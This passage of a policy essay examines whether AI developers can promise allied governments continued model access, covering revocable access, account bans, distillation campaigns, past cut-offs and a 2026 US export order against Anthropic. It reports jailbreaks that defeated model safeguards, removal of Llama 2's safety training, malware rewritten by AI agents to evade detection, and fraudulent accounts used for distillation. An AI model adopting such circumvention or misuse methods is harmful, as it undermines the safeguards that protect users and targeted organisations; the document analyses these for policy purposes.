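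Chavez thinks Washington should also consider that each visible cut-off gives allies another reason to replace American technology, so using the power too often will weaken it. But much of that loss would come years later, when the officials who ordered the cut-off may have left office.

### What allies could withhold

If the prospect of losses to American companies does not deter Washington enough, allies may try to threaten further losses. Shamir first suggests that Europe host computing capacity, which developers badly need. By May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to pay its competitor xAI $1.25 billion a month through 2029 to rent capacity. To host capacity on that scale, Europe would first have to overcome high energy costs, slow planning and fragmented capital markets, as Shamir concedes. Woodward and Rogoyski also note that Europe's planned computing centres depend on imported chips. Withholding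 capacity would mainly hurt the developer, so the threat would deter Washington only as far as Washington cares about the developer.

Allies have more direct leverage over the American government through the supply of chips and chipmaking equipment. The Dutch company ASML leads the world in lithography, the technology that prints circuits onto chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates chip manufacturing. Without them, the United States would struggle to build the computing power its AI policy depends on. But allies already had this leverage in June, and it did not prevent the order. Chatham House reports that Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost that access within days.

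Like King Stephen, the allies may not want to carry out the penalty. If the Netherlands stopped ASML's exports in response to a cut-off, it would hurt one of its most valuable companies and slow the production of chips that run the models it wants to use again. A threat to take smaller steps, such as delaying some export licences until access returns, would be easier to believe. This follows Schelling's advice to break a large threat into a series of small ones.

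Shamir also counts Britain's expertise in testing AI models as leverage, but later events weaken this argument. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had reviewed them, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). The US government evidently values its own review more than early results from the British institute.

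Allies would have more bargaining power with Washington if they acted together. *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, by Greif, Milgrom and Weingast, studies a similar problem in medieval trade, where rulers wanted foreign merchants to believe that they would be safe. Losing one merchant did a ruler little harm, but a guild could organise many of them to stay away. Because this threat made rulers' promises believable, rulers had reason to encourage guilds, and trade grew after the guilds formed. Washington might likewise gain if allied customers organised, since they could trust its promises more and buy more from its companies.

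Washington may fear that such a group would use its power for other ends. *Demonstrating Restraint (2026)*, which examines how the United States could commit itself to limits on its use of powerful AI, warns that tools for making commitments might help adversaries coerce the country. It recommends research on commitments tied to reasonable demands, such as respect for other countries' sovereignty. An agreement that linked chip equipment only to continued access would fit that advice.

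The exemptions Woodward and Rogoyski want could also make it harder for allies to act together. They themselves note that Washington can restore access selectively and ask for concessions in return. The Emirates accepted limits on technology cooperation with China as part of their partnership with the United States, and other states may prefer a similar deal to joining a group whose threats they would have to help carry out.

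## The case that access should stay revocable

An unbreakable guarantee of access would keep a model available even after someone found it to be dangerous. People who regard closed models as a safety measure therefore object to unconditional access. They want the developer, or a government, to be able to restrict access after release, because nobody can test a model for everything its users will try.

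### Lending the tool without the file

The idea goes back to *Structured Access* (2022), in which Shevlane observed that a model's weights are both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use. A developer can let people use the model without letting them copy the weights. Structured access combines rules about who may use a model, and for what, with measures that stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to escape those rules. The main example at the time was OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI approved its users, barred uses such as spam, judged sensitive cases one by one, and could block anyone who broke the rules.

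Shevlane doubted that developers could get the same protection by publishing only part of a system. Microsoft researchers had tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive text. They released the model but held back the last piece of code needed to generate sentences. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it without restriction. Because publication is permanent, a developer would also have to foresee how later technology might make the model more dangerous.

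Shevlane responds to the charge that this concentrates power by arguing that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access. On this view, publishing weights lets each user run the model but gives them no say in how others run it. Public rules of access may satisfy someone who wants public control of AI, but they do less for a foreign ministry, which mostly wants to keep running the model and has no vote on rules made in Washington.

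*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes that public regulators sort AI systems into three tiers. Weak systems meant for learning could be open to anyone. Only vetted organisations could use frontier models, through services whose operators can monitor, slow or revoke access and patch or retire the models. Toh and Jain argue that a model's safety test does little to predict what people will make from its weights. They cite Lermen and colleagues, who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. Customers can do something similar through a provider's fine-tuning service, but the provider can notice and stop them.

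The top tier covers defence, aviation, finance and critical infrastructure. States most want guaranteed access for these uses, so the customers a cut-off would harm most would have the most revocable access.

### Closing accounts

Developers mostly revoke access for individual accounts. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how investigators look into suspicious activity, try to establish who is behind it, and ban the accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives examples from December 2025 to August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, had AI agents automatically rewrite its malware whenever a security product recognised it, until the product no longer did. The group targeted more than twenty organisations, mainly in Ukraine and Europe. A Chinese studio ran dating apps on which Claude played more than 4,700 invented people, who talked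 to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. If these groups had run downloaded weights, no provider could have seen what they were doing or cut off their access.

Bans are imperfect. When Anthropic closed one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic can now require suspicious users to prove their identity.

A guarantee for a ministry that signs up under its own name need not interfere much with any of this, since the ministry can promise not to write malware. But the provider would still sometimes need to act without notice. Criminals linked to the data-theft group ShinyHunters stole API keys from their victims and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A provider must be able to disable such a key at once, even if it belongs to a guaranteed customer, and then issue a new one.

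Detection also requires records. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the model's safeguards, and it acknowledges that this has a downside with customers. A state that accepted a guarantee on these terms would have to let a foreign company hold a month of its requests.

### Withdrawing a model with a dangerous flaw

No developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which are ways of getting it to do what its safeguards forbid. Anthropic suspected this in its June 2026 statement, and thought someone would probably find a jailbreak that defeats all of a model's safeguards. It planned to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to catch successful ones quickly. A developer that releases a model with this plan relies on being able to respond after release, so it cannot reasonably promise to keep serving the model whatever happens.

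Anthropic did not ask the government for such a promise either. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set out in statute and based on technical facts. It objected to the June order because it considered the reported flaw minor, and it warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

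In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) describes one possible version of such a process. A new agency would match the remedy to the danger. It might require only a patch and monitoring for a narrow jailbreak, and would reserve emergency orders for acute threats to national security. It would review a claim of such a threat within 72 hours and could then impose a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency published a written finding, confirmed by independent testers, within 30 days.

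These deadlines would not have shortened the June shutdown, which lasted less than 30 days. If the flaw was as narrow as Anthropic believed, customers would have gained from the milder remedies. A patch would have kept a ministry's benefits system running, though the model might have lost some ability, since many users already complained that Fable's safeguards blocked too much. A state might therefore find it easier to negotiate a promise of continued service than a promise that the model will keep every ability it had at signing.

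### Denying models to hostile states and rivals

When Anthropic excluded Chinese-controlled companies in September 2025, it argued that Chinese law can force them to share data and work with the intelligence services, wherever they operate and whatever their staff want. It feared that they would build tools for the Chinese military and use Claude to improve their own models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

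Distillation can turn revocable access into weights that nobody can revoke. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported more than 16 million exchanges by three Chinese laboratories through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic had traced campaigns to seven laboratories and attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. According to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anyone can download K3, so some of what Moonshot took from a closed model can no longer be taken back.

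The original model's safeguards do not carry over to a model distilled from it. Anthropic found in experiments that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges copied to train it contain little on those subjects.

Some researchers doubt that distillation contributes so much. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, pointed out that DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of the exchanges reported in February, yet had one of China's strongest models. Sokhansanj also saw no evidence that distillers were obtaining full records of a model's reasoning. Both points look weaker after Anthropic's September report, which attributed over 12 million exchanges in two weeks of July to DeepSeek and described how several laboratories extracted Claude's reasoning. Still, the number of exchanges does not show how much they improved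 the resulting model. New defences may provide a better test. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that they have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. If that holds and Chinese models keep improving at the same pace, distillation probably mattered less than Anthropic thinks.

Defences against distillation can also harm honest customers. In February Anthropic listed the signs of distillation it looks for, including huge volumes of very similar requests. A ministry that sorts benefit claims sends requests much like these, though their content is less useful for training a model. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. A wrongly suspected ministry could therefore receive worse answers without knowing it, even if its provider kept a promise never to cut it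 off. A useful guarantee would have to cover the quality of the service as well.

### How wide the exception should be

A guarantee that allows fewer reasons for withdrawal is worth more to the customer but leaves everyone else with less protection. If the invented provider in the previous section made and kept a promise with no exceptions, its customers would face no risk of losing access, but it would have to keep serving a dangerous model during a security crisis. An exception only for such crises would bring back the 2% yearly risk. If officials can present political pressure as a security matter, the risk rises to 5%, and if the company can present a chip shortage that way, it rises to 20%.

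The benefits ministry could tolerate the exception even if officials stretched it somewhat, but the cyber defender could not accept it even if they applied it honestly, because the defender breaks even at a yearly risk of about 1.7%. The conflict is worst in cyber defence because the defender needs the model's ability to find flaws in software, and that same ability makes others want to withdraw the model.

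Much therefore depends on whether anyone can confine the exception to safety, and statements by companies and governments give little reason to think so. In one paragraph of its 2025 announcement, Anthropic worried about both Chinese military use and Chinese firms competing with American and allied ones. OpenAI complained to Congress in February 2026 that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories, according to the Taipei Times (2026). In an April memo reported by ASIS International, the White House objected both that distillers strip out security protocols and that their cheap products undermine the US market. That month a House committee advanced a bill to authorise sanctions on distillers, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the whole campaign as a new round of technology controls, driven by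 American unease about China's open models.

American companies also disagree about which customers are a threat. The Financial Times reported in July that OpenAI and Google were serving Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to the Taiwanese outlet 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with alleged links to the Chinese military. OpenAI replied that it bars direct access from China but allows some companies with Chinese ownership to use its services from permitted countries. Anthropic's rule would exclude those subsidiaries. A customer whose contract allowed withdrawal for "security reasons" could not tell from that clause which view its provider would take next year.

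The security concerns can be valid even though the motives behind them are mixed. Alibaba could be both a competitor and a channel to the Chinese military. Sokhansanj suggests first deciding which problem a measure should solve. Fraudulent access calls for better detection, and the spread of dangerous abilities calls for tests of whether distillation adds to those abilities. Neither problem justifies shielding the laboratories from competition.

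The drafters of a guarantee could follow this approach by tying withdrawal to facts that an outsider can check, such as whether the customer used false identities, who owns it, and whether an independent tester has reproduced the flaw. A state can avoid committing fraud and knows who owns its companies, so exceptions on these grounds would be a small burden for most allies. But it can do nothing about a flaw in someone else's model, so Rasser's written findings and graded remedies would help it most in those cases. Independent confirmation was needed in June because the alarm reportedly came from Amazon, which both sells Anthropic's models and competes with it. A test by someone else would have been more useful than guesses about Amazon's motives.

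### If others already have the weights

Critics of revocability reply that withdrawing a model protects only against people who have nothing comparable to switch to. Anthropic's own evidence partly supports them. When Fable 5's safeguards hindered Zhipu's attempt to distil the model's cyber abilities, Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. The attackers in Anthropic's cyber cases did their damage with Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and Anthropic found no such activity on Fable or Mythos. This is evidence that the newest models' safeguards work, but it also means that an attacker could do similar damage with an open-weight model as capable as the older Claude models.

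Frequent cut-offs also weaken the power to revoke access, as Chavez warned. Rasser fears they will push developers and governments towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and now close to the frontier. Once users have moved, no American provider can monitor them or cut them off.

Defenders of revocability can answer that a delay is still useful. Suppose open weights catch up with a closed model nine months after its release. If someone discovers a dangerous flaw in the second month, withdrawing access keeps the model's abilities from attackers for seven months, during which others can repair vulnerable software. If the discovery comes in the eighth month, withdrawal gains only one month. Anyone deciding whether to withdraw access should first ask Sokhansanj's question of whether existing open models already offer attackers the same help.

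After the nine months, the developer could promise to keep serving the model without giving up much safety, but by then the customer could download a substitute and would gain little from the promise.

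## Do companies keep access open? The record since 2024

A provider's past behaviour is some guide to whether it would keep a promise of access. Since 2024 OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic have all cut off customers without a government publicly ordering them to, although Microsoft blamed local regulation. These are the best-documented cases:

| Cut-off | Who lost access | Notice | Stated reason | Reversed? |
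|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2024 | Developers in China and other unsupported countries | About two weeks | Unsupported region | No |
| Microsoft, October 2024 | Individual developers in mainland China | Four days | Local regulation | No |
| Anthropic, June 2025 | Windsurf, a maker of coding software | Less than a week | Reported sale to OpenAI, scarce computing power | Yes, with a newer model, after about six weeks |
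| Anthropic, summer 2025 | OpenAI | None reported | Breach of terms | No, but Anthropic allowed benchmarking and safety tests |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Companies more than 50% owned from unsupported regions | None stated | Security and competition | No |

### One set of models, two sellers

In 2024, OpenAI blocked users it had never agreed to serve. Lu notes in *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China* that mainland China and Hong Kong were not on the list of supported countries when ChatGPT came out. Developers in China could still often reach the API through their software, even when they could not use the ChatGPT website, and Lu thinks OpenAI may have known where the requests were coming from. Before June 2024, OpenAI had not explicitly told these developers that it would block them, and some had built products on its models. Its emails that month gave them about two weeks, until 9 July,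 the enforcement date Caixin reported.

OpenAI did not explain why it acted when it did. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China* (2024), a spokeswoman confirmed only that the company was taking more steps to block traffic from unsupported regions. Lu speculates that OpenAI may have worried about Chinese hackers or about developers copying its models, or wanted to get ahead of export controls on closed models that the Commerce Department was then considering. If the last guess is right, the decision was less voluntary than it looked. Neither account mentions a refund or a way to appeal.

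Chinese customers could still get the same models from Microsoft, which sells them through its Azure cloud. On 25 June, the day many developers heard from OpenAI, Microsoft posted a guide on the Chinese app WeChat explaining how to move their work to Azure. According to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Won’t Follow OpenAI in Blocking China’s Access to AI Models*, Microsoft said nothing had changed for eligible customers in China, whom it served with models running in other countries. It said the same about Hong Kong in the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft maintains AI services in Hong Kong*. Liu and Osawa report in *OpenAI’s China Ban Doesn’t Apply to Microsoft’s Azure China* that three Azure customers in China confirmed they had access.

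For individual developers this lasted little more than three months. On 17 October 2024 Microsoft told them by email that it would end their service on 21 October. Liu's *Microsoft to Stop Azure OpenAI Service for Individual Developers in China* cites a developer who said Microsoft's sales team had promised in June that the service would face no regulatory obstacles and that Microsoft would resolve any compliance risks. This is the closest thing in the record to a broken promise of access, though it rests on one person's memory of a sales conversation. In the email, quoted in Feng's *Microsoft closes Azure subscription for individuals to access OpenAI in mainland China*, Microsoft blamed "local regulatory requirements". These were presumably Chinese rules, in which case the developers lost the service because of their own government.

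Companies in China kept access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft for at least 28 months after OpenAI stopped developers there from using its own API. In June 2026, Ford and Hawkins reported in *Microsoft makes big AI inroads in China by selling OpenAI models* that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was on track to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services. Ant Group, Meituan and Tencent were also large customers. In November, The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI* described advanced talks on about $500 million more, mostly for OpenAI's models.

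Two sellers of the same models thus made opposite decisions about the same country. Lu, drawing on the commentator Kevin Xu, attributes this to sales quotas. Microsoft's staff had quotas to fill in every region, whereas OpenAI had none and could more easily leave a market for other reasons. Ford and Hawkins give this some support. They saw a transcript in which a Microsoft executive told staff that Azure's AI revenue had roughly tripled in China in the year to June 2025 and was growing faster there than in any other sales territory. OpenAI complained privately that Microsoft was doing too little to stop Chinese companies from copying the models, but Microsoft kept selling.

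This is decent evidence that revenue can keep access open, but only weak evidence that OpenAI ignored revenue. Liu reports that OpenAI was entitled to 20% of Microsoft's income from selling OpenAI's models, so for every $100 that a Chinese company moved from OpenAI to Azure, OpenAI would still have received $20. Microsoft wasn't risking much of its business either, since China brought in only about 1.5% of its revenue in 2024. CNA's *US lawmakers seek Microsoft briefing on reported AI deal talks with ByteDance* (2026) reports that US lawmakers have asked Microsoft to explain the ByteDance talks, so its willingness to stay may soon face a harder test.

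The case also shows when a second seller is useful. One did not help Anthropic's customers in June 2026, because the order bound Anthropic itself. In China, Microsoft could keep serving OpenAI's models after OpenAI left because, according to Ford and Hawkins, the two companies' partnership lets Microsoft set its own policy there. A state worried that a developer might withdraw access could ask for a similar arrangement, in which a cloud firm has an independent right to keep serving the model. This would not help against a government that can give orders to both companies.

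### Excluding customers by ownership

Anthropic's rule of September 2025 went further than OpenAI's block because it applied to customers in countries that Anthropic serves. Until then, a Singapore company with a Chinese parent seems to have met Anthropic's location requirements. Anthropic said in its announcement that companies from restricted regions were still using its services, in part through such subsidiaries. The announcement set out no transition period, exceptions or appeal, and it gave no estimate of the revenue Anthropic would lose. Such an estimate would help in judging how much income a provider will give up to exclude customers it distrusts.

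Few allied ministries need to worry about this rule directly, but it could affect their suppliers. If a Chinese group bought 60% of the shares in a Dutch company that runs hospital software on Claude, the company would become ineligible. A hospital that wanted secure access would have to track who owned its contractors, or hold its own account with Anthropic.

In 2026 Anthropic mostly tightened enforcement of its rule rather than the rule itself. It began checking identities in April, and may now ask a user for a government document and a selfie, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026). In July it stepped up detection after reports that Chinese companies, including Ant Group and ByteDance, were still getting around its restrictions, according to Chang's *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (2026).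 From 20 November OpenAI also required services that give users direct access to its models to get its approval, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026).

Enforcement has been incomplete throughout, but this should not reassure a state. A ministry can hardly run its benefits system on an account it has to disguise, and it would have no contract to rely on if the provider noticed.

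In November, Russian media reported that Anthropic was about to exclude employees of Russian companies even if they worked abroad. *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026), from the independent news outlet Meduza, explained that this was already the rule. Meduza compared Anthropic's lists of supported countries from May and November and found them identical. The confusion arose from Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on 8 October and effective from 12 November. Anthropic gave five weeks' notice, more than in September 2025, though most of the changes only clarified existing rules. It also says it will email customers when it updates its commercial terms or its policy on supported regions.

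Users have described uneven results from the identity checks. In accounts collected by EconoTimes, one user said they had passed a review with a Chinese passport but later lost access, and another said Anthropic had approved them on 31 October and shut them out after a second review on 12 November. Others said they had shown Chinese passports and kept their access. In October, Meduza had reported similar complaints from Russian passport holders. The published rules base eligibility on location and ownership, so a passport alone should not disqualify anyone. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether it had other evidence against these users or made mistakes.

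Even under a guarantee, a customer that meets every condition can lose access because the provider wrongly believes that it doesn't. A ministry would want a named person to call, a deadline for an answer, and service that continues while the provider checks. The users in these accounts seem to have had none of this, and some said that the support pages kept sending them back to where they started.

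### Cutting off competitors

Windsurf's case is in some ways more worrying than the exclusions of Chinese companies, because Windsurf was a customer in a supported country. It made a coding assistant and recommended Anthropic's models to its users. In early June 2025, Anthropic told Windsurf that it would lose nearly all the capacity it bought directly for three versions of Claude. Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), Windsurf's own account, says that the notice was less than a week and that the company had always been willing to pay.

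Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the reasons a few days later. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025), the main one was the report that OpenAI was buying Windsurf. Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic was also short of computing power and preferred to use it for lasting partnerships. Its decision shows that a real provider can be tempted to cut off customers when chips run short, as the invented provider in an earlier section was.

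Windsurf was partly protected because it could buy a little capacity from other companies that served Claude, and users could connect their own Anthropic accounts to its software. It stopped offering the affected models directly to users on its free plan, and cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to shift some demand to it. On 16 July it announced that all paying users again had direct access to Claude, this time to the newer Sonnet 4. By then OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf had fallen through, and Cognition, another maker of AI coding tools, had agreed to buy the company.

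Anthropic restored Windsurf's access soon after its main reason for withdrawing it was gone. This is somewhat reassuring for people who trust commercial incentives, since Anthropic evidently wanted the business back. But Windsurf could not have removed that reason except by refusing to be bought, and six weeks is a long gap for a company whose users can switch to a competitor in minutes.

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude at the end of July 2025. It accused OpenAI of breaking its terms, which bar customers from using Claude to build a competing product, according to an extract from WIRED's report in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, before GPT-5 launched. OpenAI had also connected Claude to its internal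 tools to compare the two companies' models on coding, writing and safety. It called this standard industry practice and said it was disappointed by the cutoff, The American Bazaar reports. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

That exception covers much of what OpenAI said it had been doing. The two companies apparently disagreed about when comparing a competitor's model becomes using it to improve one's own, and Anthropic could settle the question because it controlled the service. This is a small example of the residual control that Grossman and Hart describe.

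Neither dispute directly matters much to a ministry that sorts benefit claims, because it doesn't compete with AI companies. The disputes matter more to governments that want to rent the best American model while they pay for a national one. If a public laboratory used Claude to write the training code for its own language model, Anthropic could reasonably ask whether the laboratory was building a competing product. A state in this position should settle that question before it signs a contract, or keep the laboratory's work on a separate account so that a dispute about research doesn't interrupt public services.

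### What the contracts promise

Few of these cut-offs look like breaches of contract, because standard terms guarantee little. Besides requiring 30 days' notice to end a contract for convenience, Anthropic's terms give a customer in serious breach 30 days to fix it, according to an excerpt recorded by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. But Anthropic can suspend the service immediately over many of the same breaches. A customer may therefore save the contract by fixing the breach but still lose access in the meantime.

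Windsurf received much less than 30 days' notice. Its contract is not public, so it is unclear whether Anthropic owed it more. Anthropic cut the capacity it sold to Windsurf rather than announcing the end of a contract. An agreement can stay in force while the provider reduces the service to a small fraction of what the customer needs. A state that negotiated a guarantee would therefore want it to specify a volume of use, such as tokens per day, and who gets served first when computing power is short.

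Customers would not be compensated for the interruption either. Anthropic disclaims liability for suspensions, including for lost data and lost profits, in terms quoted by ConductAtlas. In the hostage model, the standard contract sets *K*, the amount a provider forfeits by cutting access, at roughly zero. Only the revenue it would lose and the reaction of other customers would then deter a provider from cutting access.

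Providers behave more predictably when they retire old models. Anthropic gave 61 days' notice for Claude Sonnet 4.5, one day more than it promises. In *Prepare for model version retirement in Azure OpenAI*, Microsoft told customers to move their applications to a replacement model by 5 July 2024 to keep them working. A bank can plan around a notice like that. Customers did not get close to two months' notice in any of the five cut-offs in the table.

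However, a provider can easily keep its promises about retiring models. It picks the date, usually has a newer model to sell, and loses little by running the old one for a few more weeks. Keeping those promises is therefore poor evidence of how it would treat a customer it had a strong reason to drop.

### How far the record can be trusted

None of the customers in the table is known to have had a contract that promised continued access, and providers have seldom offered such a guarantee. The cases therefore cannot show that providers break guarantees, but they show that a provider will drop customers at short notice when it distrusts their owners or expects them to become competitors. An allied government currently falls into neither group. But Anthropic widened its definition of an unacceptable customer in a single announcement, and without a guarantee it could do so again.

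The record is also a biased sample. Journalists write about customers who lose access and hardly ever about the many who renew their contracts, which makes providers look less reliable than they are. But small customers who lose an account may never reach the news, and large ones may settle a dispute quietly to avoid embarrassment. It is hard to say which bias is larger.

Even a spotless record since 2024 would prove little, because it would be so short. If a provider has a 5% chance each year of breaking its promises, the chance that it keeps them for *n* years is 0.95ⁿ, which stays above 5% until *n* reaches 59. Ruling out a yearly risk of 5% with 95% confidence would therefore take 59 years of kept promises. Ruling out a risk of 2%, the level that suited the benefits ministry but not the cyber defender, would take 149 years. Watching three companies for two and a half years provides seven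 and a half years of evidence in total. If all three had kept every promise, that would rule out only a yearly risk above about 33%.

Counting customers instead of companies would give a larger but misleading number. A thousand ministries renting from Anthropic for a year would not be a thousand separate tests, because one policy change could cut them all off on the same day, as the September 2025 rule did to every company it covered.

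Better data would still help a ministry estimate the ordinary risks, such as losing access over a commercial dispute or by mistake. As of 12 November 2026, Anthropic had not published how many identity checks it had made or how many accounts it had closed as a result, according to EconoTimes. Providers could report how many business and government customers they cut off each year, for what reason, with how much notice and for how long. Figures on successful appeals would show how often mistakes happen. Governments could publish the continuity clauses they have negotiated, which would show whether a large customer can get much better terms than the standard ones. If several governments had obtained firm promises of capacity and compensation, the weak standard terms would matter less.

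A ministry could learn much less from such figures about security crises, because these are rare. In June 2026, everyone lost access to the strongest models because of a security alarm, and the US government made that decision.

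## Can a company promise access against its own government?

Anthropic still wanted to sell Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the day it switched them off. It publicly called the government's order a misunderstanding but obeyed within hours. The case shows that a provider's home government can stop it from keeping a promise of access, even when the provider wants to keep it.

### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's account of the episode, they share the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards that block help with cyberattacks and also block a good deal of harmless security work. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software and infrastructure. A week earlier, 9to5Mac (2026) had reported that the programme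 was growing to about 200 organisations, reportedly including NATO and Samsung, with partners in more than 15 countries.

Governments were already involved in deciding which foreigners got Mythos. Japan's three largest banks learned in May, during meetings in Tokyo with US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that they would receive an earlier version, according to AESOP Academy (2026). GARP (2026) reports that British banks still had not arranged access at the end of that month.

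Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday, 12 June. Lutnick ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, under threat of criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter mentioned a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries of concern would use the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), but Anthropic said it contained no specifics. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut everyone out that evening.

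Accounts of the trigger differ. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards. He said that the White House had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports both his account and Anthropic's reply that the flaw was narrow and exposed only minor vulnerabilities. SiliconANGLE credits a British team with the discovery, but Anthropic later attributed it to researchers at Amazon.

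Anthropic then tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could write the one piece of exploit code in Amazon's report. The company had an interest in that result. However, it also says that the Commerce Department's own testing centre found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, so the department probably overreacted. If Sacks is right about the refusal, customers around the world lost the model because of an argument over a patch, and they did not know the argument was happening.

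Britain spent the weekend asking for an exemption. One source put the chance of special treatment at "zero", according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, and officials indicated that any relaxation would more likely apply worldwide. A Trump administration official told the New York Post that exempting another country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical" (reposted as Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models*, 2026).

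The official's argument was reasonable for Fable. If anyone with an account could turn the model into a weapon, a criminal with a British account was as dangerous as any other. Exempting allies works well only when the danger comes from who the customer is rather than from the product. The argument was much weaker for Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations could use, and two weeks later the US government accepted this for American organisations.

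On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The list covered more than 100 companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Anthropic described them as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, so this first exemption was neither worldwide nor aimed at allies. Fable stayed under the controls until 30 June, when Lutnick lifted them for both models. Fable went back on sale the next day.

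Customers got back a slightly different product. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. When a request is blocked, Fable's users receive a notice and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. A company that used Fable to maintain software might therefore have regained access to the model it was paying for, but found that Opus 4.8 now handled some of its work.

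### Whether an answer is an export

American export law covers technology and software as well as physical goods. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security usually publishes a draft rule and takes comments before it restricts something new. It can skip that process by notifying a single company in writing that a particular transaction now needs a licence. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter, and it takes effect at once.

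Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says the department has fairly regularly used such letters to stop American firms from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The June letter covered every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for that breadth, particularly since one of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users in a short list of countries. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

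The letter applied to people inside the United States through the rule on deemed exports. If an American company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the country, the law treats this as an export to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residence. The rule exempts US citizens and permanent residents but covers, for example, a Canadian engineer on a work visa at Anthropic's headquarters. This is how Anthropic's own staff lost access to the model.

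It is much less clear that the law applies to an ordinary user. Suppose a hospital in Lyon sends Fable some code and asks it to find the bug. The hospital gets a few paragraphs of text, but no weights. Whether Anthropic has exported anything depends on whether sending that text counts as releasing the model.

There are good reasons to think it does not. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau said that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export controls, a step that would have been unnecessary if the law already covered such access. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that in 2016 the bureau said theoretical or potential access to a technology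 is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. According to Gizmodo, Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot or API access at all.

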